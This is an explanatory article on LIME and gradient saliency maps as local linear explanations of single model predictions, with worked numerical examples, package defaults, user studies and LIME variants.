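# Local linear explanations of model predictions: what LIME and gradient saliency can and cannot express

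## What a local linear explanation is

A local linear explanation describes one prediction of a machine-learning model with a list of weights, one for each part of the input. The whole model may be far too complicated for people to read, but close to a single input, a weighted sum of the input's parts may give nearly the same outputs, and people can read that. Two well-known methods produce these weights. Gradient saliency takes them from the derivative of the model's output at the input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a linear function to the results.

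### One prediction from a model too large to read

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number f(x), called the score. The input is made up of features, which can be anything that can be given its own weight, such as a column in a table of patients, a word in an email, a pixel, or a patch of pixels. The score is whichever output someone wants to understand, such as the probability of flu or an image classifier's output for "gorilla". A classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand scores for every image, and each score needs its own explanation.

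Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that such models are preferable where feasible, but point out that many current models, including large language models, have no known form that a person can follow in this way.

Someone who has to act on one prediction may not need to understand the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. They also show how a good accuracy figure can mislead. Their classifier for sorting newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94%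 of held-out posts right. When they explained one of its predictions, large weights fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. The classifier had picked up an accident of the dataset, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

The reason for a prediction can also vary between inputs in the same class. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) worked with a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by petal and sepal size. *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* mainly in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. A single weight for petal size for all flowers would therefore have the wrong sign for one of these two species.

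### Why people can read a linear function

A linear function multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If feature i increases by δ and the other features stay the same, the score changes by wᵢδ, because the constant and all the other terms cancel when we subtract the old score from the new one. This change doesn't depend on the starting values of the features, so the weight wᵢ is always the change in score per unit increase in feature i.

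Suppose a flu score is 0.1 + 0.2t + 0.15h, where t is the number of degrees Celsius above 37 and h is 1 if the patient has a headache and 0 otherwise. Going from one degree of fever to two raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50 without a headache and from 0.45 to 0.65 with one, a rise of 0.2 in both cases. In a more complex model, an extra degree might raise the score more in a patient with a headache, and then no single number could describe its effect.

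A linear function can still be hard to read. Its weights depend on units. The weight on a fever is 0.2 in degrees Celsius but 0.11 in degrees Fahrenheit, so a larger weight need not mean a more important feature. Correlation between features is a harder problem. We usually interpret a weight by holding every other feature constant, but Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that weights no longer give adequate information about each feature's contribution when one feature depends on another. Length is also a problem because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, nobody can take in an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features carry significant weight.

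### Two ways to find the line

One feature is enough to show how the two approaches differ. Take a made-up flu model that looks only at body temperature t and outputs

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(t − 38)))

This is an S-shaped curve that stays close to 0 at normal temperatures, passes 0.5 at 38 °C and levels off near 1 in a high fever. The patient's temperature is exactly 38 °C.

The first approach uses the derivative, the limit of [f(t + h) − f(t)] / h as the step h shrinks to zero. For this curve the derivative is 2·f(t)·(1 − f(t)), which is 0.5 per degree at 38. The tangent is the line with that slope through the patient's point on the curve.

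The second approach never looks at the formula. It runs the model at 36, 37, 38, 39 and 40 degrees and picks the line with the smallest total squared error on those five scores. That line has a slope of 0.27. (LIME would also give the nearer copies more influence on the fit.)

| Temperature (°C) | Model's score | Tangent at 38 | Line fitted to the five scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 0.02 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
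| 37 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 39 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.04 |

The tangent is very accurate for small steps away from 38 but useless two degrees away, where it gives an impossible probability of 1.5. The fitted line stays within about 0.11 of the model at all five temperatures, but it understates the steepness at 38 by nearly half. I would not call either slope an error, because 0.5 is the rate of change for a small step and 0.27 is the trend over a range of four degrees. If the five temperatures lie between 37.8 and 38.2 instead, the fitted slope is 0.49, almost the same as the tangent's.

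Both slopes are specific to this patient. For a patient with a temperature of 40 degrees, the curve is nearly flat. The tangent has a slope of 0.035, and a line fitted to the scores from 38 to 42 degrees has a slope of 0.11.

With many features, the derivative becomes the gradient, the list of the score's rates of change, one for each feature, at one input. The tangent line becomes the linear function

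f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g₁(x₁ − x₀₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ − x₀ₙ)

where x₀ is the input to explain and gᵢ is the rate of change for feature i. The fitted line becomes a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near x₀.

Software computes a gradient by working backwards through every operation in the model, so it needs internal access to the model's structure and learned parameters. Fitting a surrogate requires only query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the scores, which is usually all that a customer of a commercial prediction service has.

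The division is not quite strict, because anyone with query access can estimate a derivative by changing one feature slightly and running the model again. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and this method needs at least one query for each, whereas a single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The gradient is also no help for some models. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its score changes in steps. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it does not exist, but a fitted line still captures the overall slope across them.

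### Origins

Both ideas already appear in Baehrens and colleagues (2010), who defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as that feature increases, and its size shows how strongly. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a second, smooth classifier to those labels and took its gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to neural networks that classify photographs and drew it as a saliency map, an image in which each pixel's brightness shows the size of its gradient. They started from a linear score, where the weights rank the pixels by importance, and treated the gradient as the nearest equivalent for a network. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 as a method for explaining any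 classifier in terms of words or image patches, even when the model itself uses inputs that are harder for people to interpret.

A third method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is usually discussed alongside LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines each feature's credit as the change in the model's expected score when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score.

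LIME's surrogate has the same additive form, but Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings do not guarantee that sum. They also prove that SHAP's numbers are the only ones of this form with three properties they consider desirable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only for a given rule for scoring an input when only some of its features are known, and that the choice of rule affects the numbers.

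### Where people use these methods now

Evidence about use is consistent with this, though it comes mostly from small samples. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family of methods that give each feature a number for its share of a score. They named 16 such techniques. Just over half of all respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Researchers' attention has partly shifted to other topics. Of 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, only 18% dealt with feature attribution or saliency maps, though a language model sorted the papers and its labels are approximate.

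For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods. Their applications included matching résumés to jobs, detecting hate speech and misinformation, and finding out why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. Eleven considered the methods insufficient for their purposes. Beyond text, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists applications of LIME in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. *XAI-Arena* (2026) still includes SHAP and LIME among the common methods in practice.

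People's opinions of the explanations seem to depend a good deal on who they are. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave LIME's explanations of a cardiovascular risk model 3.1 out of 5, and one commented that they were too technical for routine use. The clinicians gave a SHAP chart 4.5, but it summarised the whole model, which is easier to show than the reasons for one patient's score. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software experts saw LIME and SHAP explanations of a text classifier, and half preferred LIME for its clarity and ease of use.

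Large language models pose two extra problems. Their output is text, so someone first has to choose a number as the score, such as the probability of the answer the model originally gave. Running them hundreds of times on altered prompts also takes a lot of compute, and some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 thought the usual methods were infeasible for models that large.

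Two recent papers try to explain a model's output with fewer calls to that model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as features, about 15 to 24 per prompt. It deletes some of them, queries the model with the rest and fits a weighted linear function, as LIME does. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes text written by a closed model and computes the weights from a smaller open model's estimates of how likely that text is under altered prompts. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the weights describe the smaller model, and applying them to the closed model assumes that both models respond to the prompt in the same way.

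Deleting words also tends to leave broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead uses a language model to write fluent variants. It reports scores 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME on ROC-AUC, which measures how well the weights rank the relevant words above the others.

### What users want to know

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that users ask about AI products and discussed it with 20 design practitioners at IBM. They paired feature weights for a single prediction with the question "why", and left "what if" and "how could I get a different result" to other kinds of explanation. But "why" is a loose word. A person who asks it about a score may have any of these questions in mind:

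- **What happens if I nudge this feature?** The gradient gives the rate of change directly, as long as the nudge is small.
- **What happens if I remove it?** Someone has to decide what goes in the feature's place, such as an average value or a grey patch. This replacement is the baseline, and a different baseline can give a different answer.
- **Do two features work together?** The user suspects an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A weighted sum gives every feature a fixed effect.
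- **Why did these two cases differ?** Two loan applicants with similar files get different scores. Each applicant's weights describe the model near that applicant's own file, and neither list has to account for the gap between them.
- **Does the model use a forbidden attribute?** An auditor who asks about ethnicity wants an answer for every applicant, and wants to know about stand-ins such as a postcode too. A weight of zero for one applicant covers only inputs close to that applicant's.

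## Producing a LIME explanation

Suppose a sentiment model gives the film review "not bad film" a score of 0.7, where 1 is fully positive. LIME deletes some of the words, runs the model on the rest, and repeats this with other deletions. It then fits one weight per word to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. Each step has settings, and for this review one of them determines whether "bad" gets a positive or a negative weight.

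### The objective

Take an input x with M features. A mask z is a string of M zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that stays and a 0 for each one that goes. The mask 101 turns the review into "not film". Write x_z for the copy that mask z produces. The surrogate g works on the mask and never sees the input itself:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as the surrogate that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

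ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), over all g in G

G is the set of surrogates that someone is willing to read. Here it contains the linear functions of the mask, although the definition also allows decision trees or lists of rules. The first term, L, measures how badly g imitates the model f near x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))²

For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the model's score and the surrogate's output, then multiplies the result by π(z), which is close to 1 for copies that resemble the original and smaller for the rest. L is the sum of these weighted squares. A low L means high fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on inputs near x.

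The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most K weights are nonzero and to infinity otherwise, so K limits the number of features in the explanation. Without this penalty, minimising L would nearly always produce a surrogate that uses every feature.

When a classifier has several classes, LIME can use the same copies to explain each one, because the model returns the scores for all classes at once.

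### Choosing readable features

LIME first needs features that people can recognise, whatever form the model's own inputs take. For text, the default feature is a distinct word. Switching off a word removes every occurrence of it, according to the documentation of lime, the Python package that Ribeiro and his co-authors released. The alternative is to treat each position as a separate feature, so that a word can matter the first time it appears and not the second. The documentation recommends this only for models that use word order. Most current language models use word order, so the default suits them poorly.

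An image has too many pixels, each too small, to explain individually, so LIME groups them into patches of similar colour called superpixels. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default grouping algorithm, quickshift, which clusters pixels by three colour values and two position coordinates. Quickshift divided one of the paper's example photographs into 72 patches. Larger patches give a shorter explanation and require fewer copies of the image, but a patch that covers both an animal's ear and the wall behind it gets a single weight for both.

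Tables need different treatment because a column such as age has no natural "off" state. The package divides each numerical column into four ranges with equal shares of the training data, and the feature records whether a value falls in the same range as the explained row's value. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues explain in *bLIMEy* (2019) that the resulting weight compares having a value inside that range with having a value anywhere outside it.

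A weight read this way can be near zero even where the model's curve is steepest. In the S-shaped flu model from the previous section, that point is 38 °C. For a patient at exactly that temperature, lower temperatures give lower scores and higher temperatures give higher ones. If other temperatures are spread evenly on both sides of the patient's range, the two differences cancel and the weight on temperature is about zero. Users can turn the ranges off and fit on the numbers themselves, which gives a weight closer to a slope. Sokol and colleagues point out that only the kernel and the sampling then keep the explanation local.

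The surrogate can only describe effects that switching its features on and off would reveal, whatever those features are. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia tone is a property of the whole picture, so weights on individual patches cannot explain the label.

### Drawing masks and filling the gaps

With three words there are only eight masks, so LIME could try them all. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 masks, still fewer than the 5,000 copies the package draws by default for text and tables. An image with 100 patches has about 10³⁰, so LIME has to sample them at random.

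To draw a copy, Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose which ones. The package's image code, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, instead flips a fair coin for each patch. Coin flips are simpler to analyse, but they leave few copies close to the original. With 20 features, they produce a copy that keeps at least 17 about once in 780 draws, compared with about once in five under the first rule.

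Each 0 in the mask calls for a baseline, and none of the options is neutral:

- In text, LIME can delete the word, which leaves a shorter and often ungrammatical sentence. If positions matter, the package puts the string "UNKWORDZ" in the gap. That keeps the other words in place, but the model has probably never seen such a word.
- In images, the 2016 paper greys out the patch. The package fills it with the patch's own average colour by default, or with a fixed colour that the user picks. The average colour avoids conspicuous blocks. However, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the weights suggests that an important patch can get a weight near zero if the replacement looks almost the same as the original. A patch of plain blue sky is an obvious candidate.
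- In tables, the replacement is another value of the same column, drawn according to how common the values are in the training data. This gives realistic values one at a time. Because LIME draws the columns separately, it can still combine them into a row that nobody would ever meet, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage.

Broken sentences, greyed-out photographs and impossible rows are off-data inputs, meaning inputs unlike any that the model receives in use. The model still returns a score for each one, and LIME fits the surrogate to these scores.

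For tables, a mask records only that a value lies in some range, but the model needs an actual number. Sokol and colleagues report that LIME draws this number at random from a bell curve fitted to the range and cut off at its edges. Two copies with the same mask can therefore get different scores, which adds noise to the explanation that the text and image versions do not have. The developers' roadmap, which uithub reproduces from the package's code repository, lists better alternatives to the ranges and better sampling around a row as work still to do.

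More copies make the weights steadier from one run to the next (discussed in the section on checking explanations), but they also take more computation, since each copy is one query to the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while the Inception image network took about ten minutes per prediction. The package draws 1,000 copies for images. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, draws only 50 by default. An image with 72 patches has more unknown weights than that, so many different sets of weights would fit the scores equally well.

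### Weighting the copies

The weight of a copy in the fit is

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width. At D = 0 the weight is 1. At D = σ it is 0.37, and at D = 2σ it is 0.02. A small σ confines the fit to copies that have lost very little, while with a very large σ all copies count the same. (The package's version of the formula has 2σ² in place of σ², as Garreau and Mardaoui write it out for images, so a given width there acts like one 1.41 times larger here.)

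For tables, the package measures the Euclidean distance between masks, whose square is the number of features that have changed. Its default width is 0.75√M for M columns. Substituting both into the formula gives exp(−s/0.5625), where s is the share of columns that have changed. The factor √M is well justified because it gives a copy with half its columns changed the same weight, 0.41, in a table with 8 columns as in one with 80. The factor 0.75 has much less justification. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) remark that the tabular version sets its width "with no further explanation". The width is also so large that even a copy with every column changed keeps a weight of 0.17, or 0.41 with the package's extra factor of two.

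For text and images, LIME uses the cosine distance, which equals 1 − √(m/M) for a mask that keeps m of M features. The kernel width is 0.25 for images and 25 for text, but the text code first multiplies the distance by 100, so the two settings are equivalent.

For the photograph with 72 patches, coin flips leave between 28 and 44 patches in place in about 95% of copies, and the default kernel gives these copies weights between 0.32 and 0.68. Almost no copies are close enough to the original for the kernel to weight them heavily, so the explanation is not very local. The fitted weights describe what each patch adds to the prediction when about half the photograph is already missing.

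Making σ smaller does not solve this by itself. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction on a wine dataset with σ set to 100, 0.75 and 0.1. Reducing σ from 100 to 0.75 changed the ranking of the features. At 0.1, all the feature weights were zero, because nearly all the weight in the fit was on the original wine, leaving nothing to compare it with. Gaudel and colleagues propose drawing the copies close to the original and weighting them equally. For images, this means fading patches partway towards black instead of switching them off completely. The method cannot work for text, because a word cannot be partly removed.

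### Keeping K features and fitting the weights

An exact solution for K = 10 out of 100 patches would require comparing about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a two-stage approximation called K-Lasso.

The first stage uses the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A strong enough penalty makes every weight exactly zero. As the penalty weakens, features enter the model roughly in order of how much they improve the fit, and LIME stops once it has K of them. Because the penalty also shrinks their weights, the second stage refits the K features without it, using weighted least squares to minimise L alone.

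By default, the package selects features differently. For K up to 6, it adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For a larger K, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. Garreau and Mardaoui consider this penalty small enough to ignore with 1,000 copies and around 100 patches. With 50 copies, or with a kernel so narrow that most copies barely affect the fit, the penalty can pull the weights noticeably towards zero.

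How large K should be depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed six words when crowd workers compared two classifiers, and ten when they marked misleading words for deletion. An explanation with a small K is easier to take in, but when two features act together, it may keep one and drop the other.

The package's defaults for the three kinds of data are as follows.

| Setting | Text | Images | Tables |
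| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature | A distinct word | A patch of similar pixels | A category, or a range of values that holds a quarter of the training data |
| Replacement | Nothing | The patch's average colour | A value drawn from the training distribution |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 (distance × 100) | 0.25 | 0.75√M |
| Features reported | 10 | All; the display highlights 5 | 10 |

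Besides the weights, the package returns two numbers that users should check first. One is the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which should be close to the model's score. The other is R², the share of the variation in the copies' scores that the surrogate accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant.

### A worked example: "not bad film"

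Suppose that the sentiment model's score depends on the three words as follows, where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

f = 0.5 − 0.1·not − 0.4·bad + 0.1·film + 0.6·not·bad

On its own, "bad" lowers the score by 0.4. The last term applies only when "not" and "bad" are both present, and it more than makes up for the loss. LIME does not know this formula and sees only the scores. With three words it can try every mask:

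| not, bad, film | Text sent to the model | Model's score | Surrogate's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | not bad film | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1, 1 | bad film | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1, 0, 1 | not film | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1, 1, 0 | not bad | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0, 0, 1 | film | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0, 1, 0 | bad | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0 | not | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (empty) | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The last column comes from a fit with equal weights on all eight copies, no penalty and K = 3. In this balanced case there is a short way to find the weights. Each word's weight is the average score of the four copies that contain it minus the average score of the four that lack it:

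- not: 0.55 − 0.35 = +0.2
- bad: 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.1
- film: 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.1

The average score over all eight copies is 0.45, and each word appears in half of them. The intercept is therefore 0.45 − ½(0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.35.

For the full review, the surrogate gives 0.35 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55, but the model gives 0.7. The surrogate is off by 0.15 on every row of the table. The squared errors add up to 0.18, and the squared deviations of the scores from their average add up to 0.30, so R² is 1 − 0.18/0.30 = 0.4. More copies would not improve the fit, because the table already includes every possible copy. The misfit comes from the interaction between "not" and "bad", which no weighted sum can reproduce, as a later section proves.

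The weights are also a poor guide to how editing the review changes its score. The package's developers suggest reading weights by subtraction. In the blog post that accompanies uithub's copy of the code, a newsgroup post has an atheism probability of 0.57, and "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31, and the blog post reports that it does. By the same rule, deleting "not" from the film review should lower the score by 0.2, but it lowers it by 0.5. Deleting "bad" should raise the score by 0.1, but it lowers it by 0.2.

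Now let nearer copies count for more. If D² is the number of missing words, as in the tabular version, a copy's weight falls by the same factor with each word it loses. The best fit then changes with σ:

| Kernel width σ | Weight of a copy missing one word | not | bad | film | Surrogate's output for the full review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 1.00 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.55 |
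| 2 | 0.78 | +0.24 | −0.06 | +0.10 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.37 | +0.34 | +0.04 | +0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | +0.49 | +0.19 | +0.10 | 0.70 |

As σ shrinks, the weights approach +0.5, +0.2 and +0.1, which are the drops in score when a single word is removed from the full review. The weight on "bad" changes sign at a σ of about 1.2, where a copy missing one word counts half as much as the original. The weight on "film" is the same at every σ because "film" doesn't interact with the other words.

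Both signs are correct, because "bad" lowers the score on average over all the copies but raises it in this review, where "not" comes right before it. A user who sees only "bad: −0.1" or only "bad: +0.2" can't tell which effect LIME measured. The documentation of eli5, another Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a neighbourhood of a different size can produce the opposite explanation.

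The explanation also depends on K. With K = 1 and equal weights, it would be only "not: +0.2". A reader would conclude that "not" is a positive word without seeing the word that makes it positive.

A model without interactions is much easier to explain. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that for a linear text model, a word's LIME weight is approximately its coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is higher when a word occurs often in the text being explained and rarely in other texts.

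### The 2016 tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in simulations and with people. In the first simulation, they checked whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews and limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it used for every prediction. With K = 10 and 15,000 copies, three times the package's default, LIME recovered over 90% of these words on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Among the alternatives, a gradient method in the style of Baehrens and colleagues had low recall, and a greedy procedure that deletes the most influential words one by one did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression.

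This is good evidence that LIME picks out the right words for simple models. But recall doesn't depend on the sign or size of the weights. The equal-weight explanation of "not bad film" would have perfect recall because it lists all three words.

A second simulation made some use of the sizes of the weights. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and labeled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed the model's output. A simulated user distrusted the prediction if removing them changed the surrogate's output. The simulated user's judgments matched the labels better with LIME than with the other methods for all four kinds of model tested.

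The experiments with people used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same data with many of the misleading words removed. They then collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects as a more realistic test.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on the new web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
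| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared the two classifiers' explanations side by side and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The worse classifier had the higher score on the usual accuracy measure. Workers saw explanations for six posts, with six words per explanation, and each of the four conditions had 100 workers. Most workers chose correctly in every condition, and LIME did better than the greedy procedure. Results also improved when an algorithm selected posts that together covered as many important words as possible, compared with random selection. Since the greedy explanations also worked well, much of the benefit probably comes from showing people the influential words at all, and less from LIME's particular weights.

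In a follow-up, crowd workers looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. Ten people took part in the first round, and each person's choices produced a new classifier. Five more people then worked on each of those classifiers, and a third round repeated the process, producing 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each classifier took about 11 minutes of human work.

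In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to recognise snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

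| Students who … | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The flaw was also well suited to LIME, because snow fills whole patches of an image and is easy to recognise. A classifier that relied on the overall tone of a photograph would have been much harder to detect.

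These tests left out several things that matter to users today. The text models used lists of words or averages of word vectors, so unlike language models, none of them took account of word order. In the experiments with people, the explanations exposed a flawed model each time. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test whether a misleading explanation can make people distrust a sound model, or trust a flawed one whose fault the explanation fails to show. They also did not report how much the weights vary between runs or with the kernel width. Later work, including that of Gaudel and colleagues, found problems with both.

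### Variants

These problems have led to many modified versions of LIME. Knab and colleagues catalogued nearly fifty in their 2025 survey and sorted them by the weakness each addresses and the step it changes. The table lists some of them.

| Step | What the variant changes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the features | Cuts the input into more meaningful parts | DSEG-LIME finds objects in images with a large segmentation model; audioLIME separates a recording into sources such as vocals, piano and drums |
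| Drawing the copies | Makes the copies more realistic, closer or less random | GMM-LIME samples from a model of the data; SS-LIME swaps words for similar ones; LSLIME samples near the closest decision boundary; DLIME takes neighbours from clusters of the training data |
| Fitting the surrogate | Changes the kernel or the type of function | OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability and fidelity; BayLIME can include prior knowledge; QLIME fits a quadratic function; LIMEtree fits decision trees |
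| Presenting the result | Replaces the list of weights | Anchors and LORE give rules; NormLIME combines many explanations into a picture of the whole model |

The step that a variant changes determines what it can repair. Better copies, such as LIME-LLM's fluent rewrites from the previous section, would make the model's scores more meaningful. But in "not bad film" the scores were exact and the sample included all eight copies, so no change to the sampling could have made a linear surrogate fit every score. That requires a different kind of surrogate, such as a quadratic function or a tree, which can represent the joint effect of "not" and "bad". Knab and colleagues use "not bad" to illustrate Anchors, whose output could be a rule that the phrase indicates a positive review. With these alternatives, the user no longer gets a short list with one number per word.

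Despite their similar names, s-LIME and S-LIME are different methods. Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME draws its copies close to the original, while S-LIME estimates how many copies are needed for a stable explanation.

It is hard to say which variant is best, because about half of those in the survey have no public code and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Papers that do compare variants with each other usually choose S-LIME and BayLIME for comparison, largely because their code is available.

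## Computing a gradient saliency map

Computing a gradient saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network on the original input, whereas LIME runs the model on hundreds or thousands of altered copies. The gradient method also needs no kernel width or random sampling. The user still has to choose which output to differentiate and how to turn the derivatives into an image, and these choices can change which features look important.

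### From a class score to a map

Simonyan and colleagues start from an image I₀ and write S(I) for the score that a network gives to an image I for one class. To the network, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Close to I₀, they replace the score with its first-order Taylor expansion, the many-feature tangent from the first section:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here wᵀI is the weighted sum of the image's numbers, with the gradient of S at I₀ as the weights, and b is a constant. The map then takes four steps:

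1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Work backwards from that score through every layer to the image, which gives all the entries of w in a single pass. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed.
3. Take the absolute value of each entry.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of its three values (red, green and blue) and draw it as brightness.

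Simonyan and colleagues hoped that the bright pixels would lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They used the brightest pixels to start a program that separates objects from backgrounds by colour. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the network had been trained only on class labels, not boxes. So the maps carry information about where the object is. It is harder to establish whether they also explain the network's choice of class.

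### A network small enough to do by hand

Take an image of three grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 3 (white). The image to explain is x = (2, 1, 0). A made-up network passes it through three hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 3)

The function max(0, a), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's score for "cat" is 2h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃.

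In the forward pass, the sums inside the brackets are 1, 2 and −2. The third unit is therefore off, the hidden values are 1, 2 and 0, and the cat score is 4.

The backward pass begins at the score, which changes by 2, 1 and 5 for each unit of change in h₁, h₂ and h₃. A ReLU passes this rate on if its sum was positive and blocks it otherwise, so the three rates become 2, 1 and 0. Each pixel then collects the rates from the units it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weights:

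- pixel 1: 2·1 + 1·1 = 3
- pixel 2: 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1
- pixel 3: 2·2 + 1·0 = 4

The tangent is 3x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ − 1, and the saliency map is (3, 1, 4). For this network the tangent is exact as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. Brightening the third pixel from 0 to 2 raises the score from 4 to 12, as the weight of 4 predicts. Beyond that point the third hidden unit switches on, so at full brightness the score is 21, but the tangent gives 16.

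### Sensitivity and contribution

The map drops the minus sign on pixel 2, so it doesn't show that brightening this pixel lowers the cat score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer maps for ordinary photographs by using absolute values. They suggest that the sign in photographs depends on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, even though both are evidence for "ball". They also recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

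Pixel 3 is the brightest in the map even though it is black in the image. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since changing that pixel would change the score fastest. But a user who asks how much each pixel contributed to the score of 4 probably expects a different answer. In a linear function, feature i adds wᵢxᵢ to the total, so one option is to multiply each gradient by the feature's value. For the three pixels, this gradient × input is (6, −1, 0). These numbers and the tangent's constant of −1 add up to the score.

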